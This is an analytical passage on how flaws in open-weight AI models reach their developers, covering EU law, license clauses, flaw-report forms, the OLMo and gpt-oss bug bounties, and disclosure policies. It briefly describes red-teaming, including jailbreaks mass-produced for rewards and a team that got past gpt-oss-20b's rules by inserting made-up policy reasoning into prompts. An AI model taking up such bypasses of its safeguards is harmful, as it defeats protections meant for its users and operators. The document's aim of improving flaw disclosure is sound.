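| What they have to report | Vulnerabilities in components | Whatever the clause describes |
| Who enforces it | National authorities | The original developer |
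| Can a firm avoid it by choosing another model? | No | Yes |

The law's main advantage in coverage is that it applies without anyone's agreement, so it would bind even a firm that downloaded a copy of a model without its license, whether or not copyright protects weights. But a license can cover much more, including dosing errors, medical devices, hosted services and models that a hospital uses only in-house.

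The law has a clearer advantage in enforcement. In the earlier example, reporting an error confidentially cost a firm 20,000. If that were in euros and the fine were the full €15 million, staying silent would have a higher expected cost than reporting whenever the chance of discovery exceeded about 0.13%. But authorities have to consider a company's size, so a small firm would probably pay far less. With a fine of €100,000, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 20%.

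The Act also makes firms that don't report upstream more likely to be caught. Manufacturers must document the vulnerabilities they learn about, and authorities can demand the documents needed to show that a product complies. A firm that kept quiet would either leave written evidence of what it knew or break a second rule by not recording it. A model developer can't demand such documents unless its license includes a right of inspection. The upstream duty hasn't started, so nobody knows yet how many firms will comply or how closely authorities will check.

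The Act also does more than a reporting clause to keep firms testing, because it requires manufacturers to test their products regularly for as long as they support them. Orrick adds that manufacturers can't just repeat the same tests and must consider whether new threats call for new ones. Firms could still test half-heartedly despite these requirements.

Complying with the Act takes much more work than complying with a reporting clause alone. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open source, a speaker named Rybczyńska explained that a manufacturer which uses 1,000 open-source projects is responsible for fixing bugs in all of them. But because the manufacturer must find, fix and document each vulnerability anyway, telling the maintainer adds little work. The Act also applies equally to competing products, whichever model they use, so a model's developer doesn't lose users by receiving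 reports.

A developer that wanted to hear about failures the Act misses could add a reporting clause to its license, but this might give it new duties under the Act. The Act doesn't treat supplying open-source software as commercial if the maker earns nothing from it. Software counts as open-source only if its license lets everyone freely use, modify and redistribute it. If an authority decided that a compulsory reporting clause restricted those freedoms, a company that gave its model away as part of its business might have to comply with the Act as a manufacturer.

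## Flaw reports and bounties without a license duty

When neither the law nor a license requires the hospital firm to report the warfarin error, the firm can still report it voluntarily. It then needs to know where to send the report and have some reason to think somebody will read it.

### Finding the right form

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organizations and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Their definition of a flaw covers any behavior that lets an AI system violate a stated or unstated policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, so it includes the warfarin error. They found five problems:

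- Many researchers don't know where to report. Some had never heard of the channels that OpenAI and Anthropic offer.
- Each system accepts different kinds of flaw and classifies them in its own way.
- The forms ask for very different amounts of information, and most omit details that developers need, such as how the reporter accessed the model.
- Recipients rarely pass reports on, so a person whose flaw affects several developers has to fill in several forms.
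- Few forms explain what to do about material that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children.

| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic's security form | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates fixes for security flaws | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
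| MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |

Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, and all three are in the table. Eight of the 12 have some process for coordinating with other organizations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models could have the same flaw.

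The experts disagreed about how long a flaw report form should be. People who report flaws wanted few questions, while people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on them.

### One report, several developers

Longpre and colleagues built their own reporting system, also called FLARE-AI, which lets people send one report to many recipients. Each report has up to 30 fields, six of which are required.

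Suppose the hospital firm puts the pharmacist's question to the unmodified base model and to two other fine-tuned versions on Hugging Face, and all three make the warfarin error. The main steps of its report would be:

1. **Classification.** The form asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves sexual abuse material. The firm answers no to all three, so it files a hazard report and skips the questions about attackers. If a patient had suffered internal bleeding, it would file an incident report.
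2. **Affected systems.** The firm names the base model, its version and the two derivatives. It may leave out its own contact details.
3. **Harm.** It selects physical injury, and rates the severity for an individual and for society separately.
4. **Evidence.** It describes the error, explains how to reproduce it and attaches the model's answers.
5. **Disclosure.** It states whether it plans to publish the error, and when.
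6. **Routing.** It can download the report and stop there, or send it to developers, coordinators and databases that the system suggests based on its answers.

The last step works best for the base model's developer, if it is one of the dozens of organizations on the list. The makers of the two derivatives may be individuals with only a Hugging Face page, where the firm would have to post publicly.

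The firm also had to find the derivatives itself. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning. Hugging Face, which helped design the system, could make derivatives easier to find because many of its model pages name the base model.

Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to changes. No one has tested whether the form increases the number of reports or gets flaws fixed sooner.

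### A bounty on OLMo

A bounty pays people for the flaws they report. Ai2 released OLMo under a license with no reporting duty. Six months later, in August 2024, hackers at the DEF CON security conference competed for cash by finding flaws in the model. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes the event from the judges' perspective. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool, an average of $37 per report.

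The judges, from Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes, a safety organization, compared each report with OLMo's model card. A participant had to show that the model systematically failed to behave as the card claimed, and one bad answer wasn't enough. This discouraged participants, and according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, the organizers raised the main reward tenfold, to $500, and added a $50 reward for a single prompt that violated the card. Participants then began mass-producing jailbreaks for $50 each, so the judges stopped paying for single jailbreaks at the end of the first day.

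One security engineer first submitted isolated jailbreaks and was frustrated when the judges rejected them. After several conversations with the judges, the engineer learned to demonstrate broader failures and eventually earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid.

Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the card could be read as supporting legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The judges changed the card to exclude that use. While reviewing other reports, they also found that the event's organizers had connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than intended.

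The reports quickly changed the documentation. McGregor and colleagues predicted that later versions of OLMo and its filter would benefit too. The changes to the card are public. By contrast, Ai2 has called the way such feedback enters closed models "undocumented and unofficial."

### OpenAI's contest for gpt-oss-20b

A year later, OpenAI offered fifty times as much money. On August 5, 2025, it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b and, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, launched a contest to find its flaws, with $500,000 in prizes. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports more than 600 teams and 5,900 participants.

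*Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by ndurner, one of the participants, describes a closing workshop hosted by an OpenAI researcher, where the winning teams presented their work. One team got past the model's rules by adding made-up reasoning about an invented policy to the user's prompt. A workshop spreads such findings among researchers but doesn't fix the copies of gpt-oss-20b that people have already downloaded.

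### What happens on discussion pages

Most people who notice a fault never enter a contest, but they can post about it on the model's page. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) labeled 662 Hugging Face discussion threads about 38 models by topic. Only 4 of the 781 labels concerned bias or content moderation, and some of those were for complaints that a model was too strict. Access, licensing and citation accounted for 137. The warfarin error might have fallen under output quality, which had 53 labels and included some false answers, so the count of 4 understates how often people report harmful behavior. Even so, users mostly wanted help getting a model and making it run.

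Security problems come up more often. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2025) used a trained classifier to find 312,868 security-related posts on Hugging Face and GitHub, then analyzed a sample of 753. Its definition of a security problem is broad and includes crashes caused by incompatible software. Fewer than 0.1% of the posts mentioned an entry in CVE, the standard catalog of software vulnerabilities, so formal records omit most of what people report.

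| Source of the problem | Problems recorded in the sample | Solutions recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software and systems | 945 | 369 |
| The model itself | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

For faults in the model itself, people usually suggested a workaround that left the model unchanged, such as a different prompt format. The table counts solutions people discussed, so it doesn't show how many faults developers fixed. A developer could have corrected a fault in its next release without replying to the thread.

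Base models on Hugging Face received an average of 2.55 security reports each, compared with 1.69 for models derived from them. Some reports therefore reach the original developer's page without any license duty. However, base models also have more users, and the figures don't show how many reports came from fine-tuners.

There is less evidence about replies. *What Do Users Ask in Open-Source AI Repositories?* (2023) examined 576 GitHub projects that accompany research papers. Only 5.9% assigned issues to a particular person, and 7.8% used labels to sort them. A company that maintains a popular model may be better organized than a researcher who has moved on to another paper. Nobody seems to have measured how often a safety report on a public page leads to new weights.

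Reports about flaws in ordinary code can go much better. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes reporting flaws in model-loading software to the maintainers of several tools and working with them to design and test fixes. Those maintainers had a process for receiving reports and code they could edit. A model's developer needs a similar process, but may have to retrain the model to fix a reported flaw.

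### What the recipient has to supply

Someone who finds a flaw first needs a contact to report it to. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Among companies that develop general-purpose models, only 8% lacked one, and Meta lists four addresses for Llama alone.

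But a channel may not accept the report. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI-specific problems in their policies, and those that did often excluded the problems most similar to the warfarin error.

| Problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
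| Hallucination (false output) | 1 | 6 |

Companies explained that they excluded model behavior such as hallucinations from their bounties because it was expected, was hard to reproduce or, in OpenAI's words, "cannot be fixed directly". Some companies accept reports of these problems through a separate channel that pays no reward, but a pharmacist who sees "hallucinations are out of scope" may still give up on reporting one.

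Someone then has to decide which reports deserve attention. The OLMo judges rejected most submissions after a quick first check and fully reviewed the rest. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports a year, spends 15 minutes on each, and gives one in five a further four hours. Reviewing them would take 250 + 800 = 1,050 hours, more than half of one person's working year, not counting the time needed to fix any flaws.

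The reviewers also need the right expertise. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer that can't judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use. For the warfarin error, the developer would either find a pharmacist to review reports or tell hospitals not to ask the model about doses.

Reporters also want a reply. Among the policies that mentioned AI, 65% included a commitment on matters such as response times, compared with 31% of the others. Credit can matter as much as money to individuals. Some OLMo participants wanted to build a record on Bugcrowd, the platform that handled the reports, because a good record there gives access to more bounties. But a hospital firm might not want its name connected with a dosing error.

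Finally, people who report flaws need legal protection. A safe harbor is a promise not to take legal action against people who test a system in good faith. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% had one, compared with 18% of the others. People who test an open-weight model on their own computers avoid the legal risk of breaking into someone else's, but they may still breach the license. Llama 4's use policy forbids intentionally circumventing safety measures, and many testers find failures by doing that. A safe harbor for such a model should promise that the developer won't end a license because of good-faith testing.

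### A duty to report without a duty to receive

In the earlier example, a failure report that took the hospital firm one day saved it an expected 1.2 days, given a 40% chance of a correction. If nobody at the developer triages reports and the chance falls to 10%, the expected saving is only 0.3 days, so the firm is better off not reporting. A license could require the report, but it wouldn't make a correction more likely.

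A duty could also produce worse reports. The best OLMo reports came from conversations in which the judges explained what evidence they needed. A firm that reports only to comply has little reason to check whether the base model makes the same error, or to answer questions afterward. If the developer never asks questions, the firm will soon learn that a vague paragraph is enough.

Unread reports could still have some value. A developer might search them after an accident, and a copy in a public database could warn other fine-tuners. But neither would reliably bring a correction, so a duty to report achieves little unless the developer also accepts a duty to receive. A license could include one in a few lines:

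> "We will acknowledge your report within 14 days and tell you what we decide. We will keep it confidential for 90 days, and we will not end your license because of anything you report."

A developer that gives its model away may be unwilling to promise this, since missing a deadline would breach its own license. Even the EU's upstream reporting law doesn't require maintainers to act on the reports they receive. The developer could instead pay an outside body to handle reports, or start with a voluntary program and add a duty to report once it knows how many reports it can manage.

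### Do commercial fine-tuners stay silent?

A developer that receives reports well might still attract the wrong ones. Most of the OLMo submissions were attempts to get past the model's safeguards, which is what hackers enjoy and do well. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, notes that OpenAI's contest rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities. A missing warning about a common blood thinner would not qualify as novel.

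Companies that build on other people's models seem to deal with failures privately. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 developers about how they prevent AI failures. Fourteen described testing for failures, 11 described refining their models or systems, and nine collected feedback from their own users. The study's summary lists 15 kinds of practice, and reporting failures to the base model's developer is not among them. Because the interviews focused on the developers' own software, some may have reported failures without mentioning it, but reporting was evidently not a prominent part of their work.

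Developers can partly correct for this by changing what they pay for. The policy researcher looked into legal advice because the OLMo contest rewarded any serious conflict with the model card. A developer could similarly pay pharmacists to test its model's advice on doses. If the developer thought to recruit them, the pharmacists could download the model and find the warfarin error without the hospital firm's help, but they couldn't find errors that exist only in the firm's private version.

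A bounty is unlikely to persuade the firm itself. In the earlier example, reporting an error confidentially cost it $20,000, and a $500 reward would offset little of that. Early access to the corrected model, or an engineer's help with the repair, might be worth more to it. A firm that has already fixed the error needs neither, so it is the most likely to stay silent unless obliged to report.
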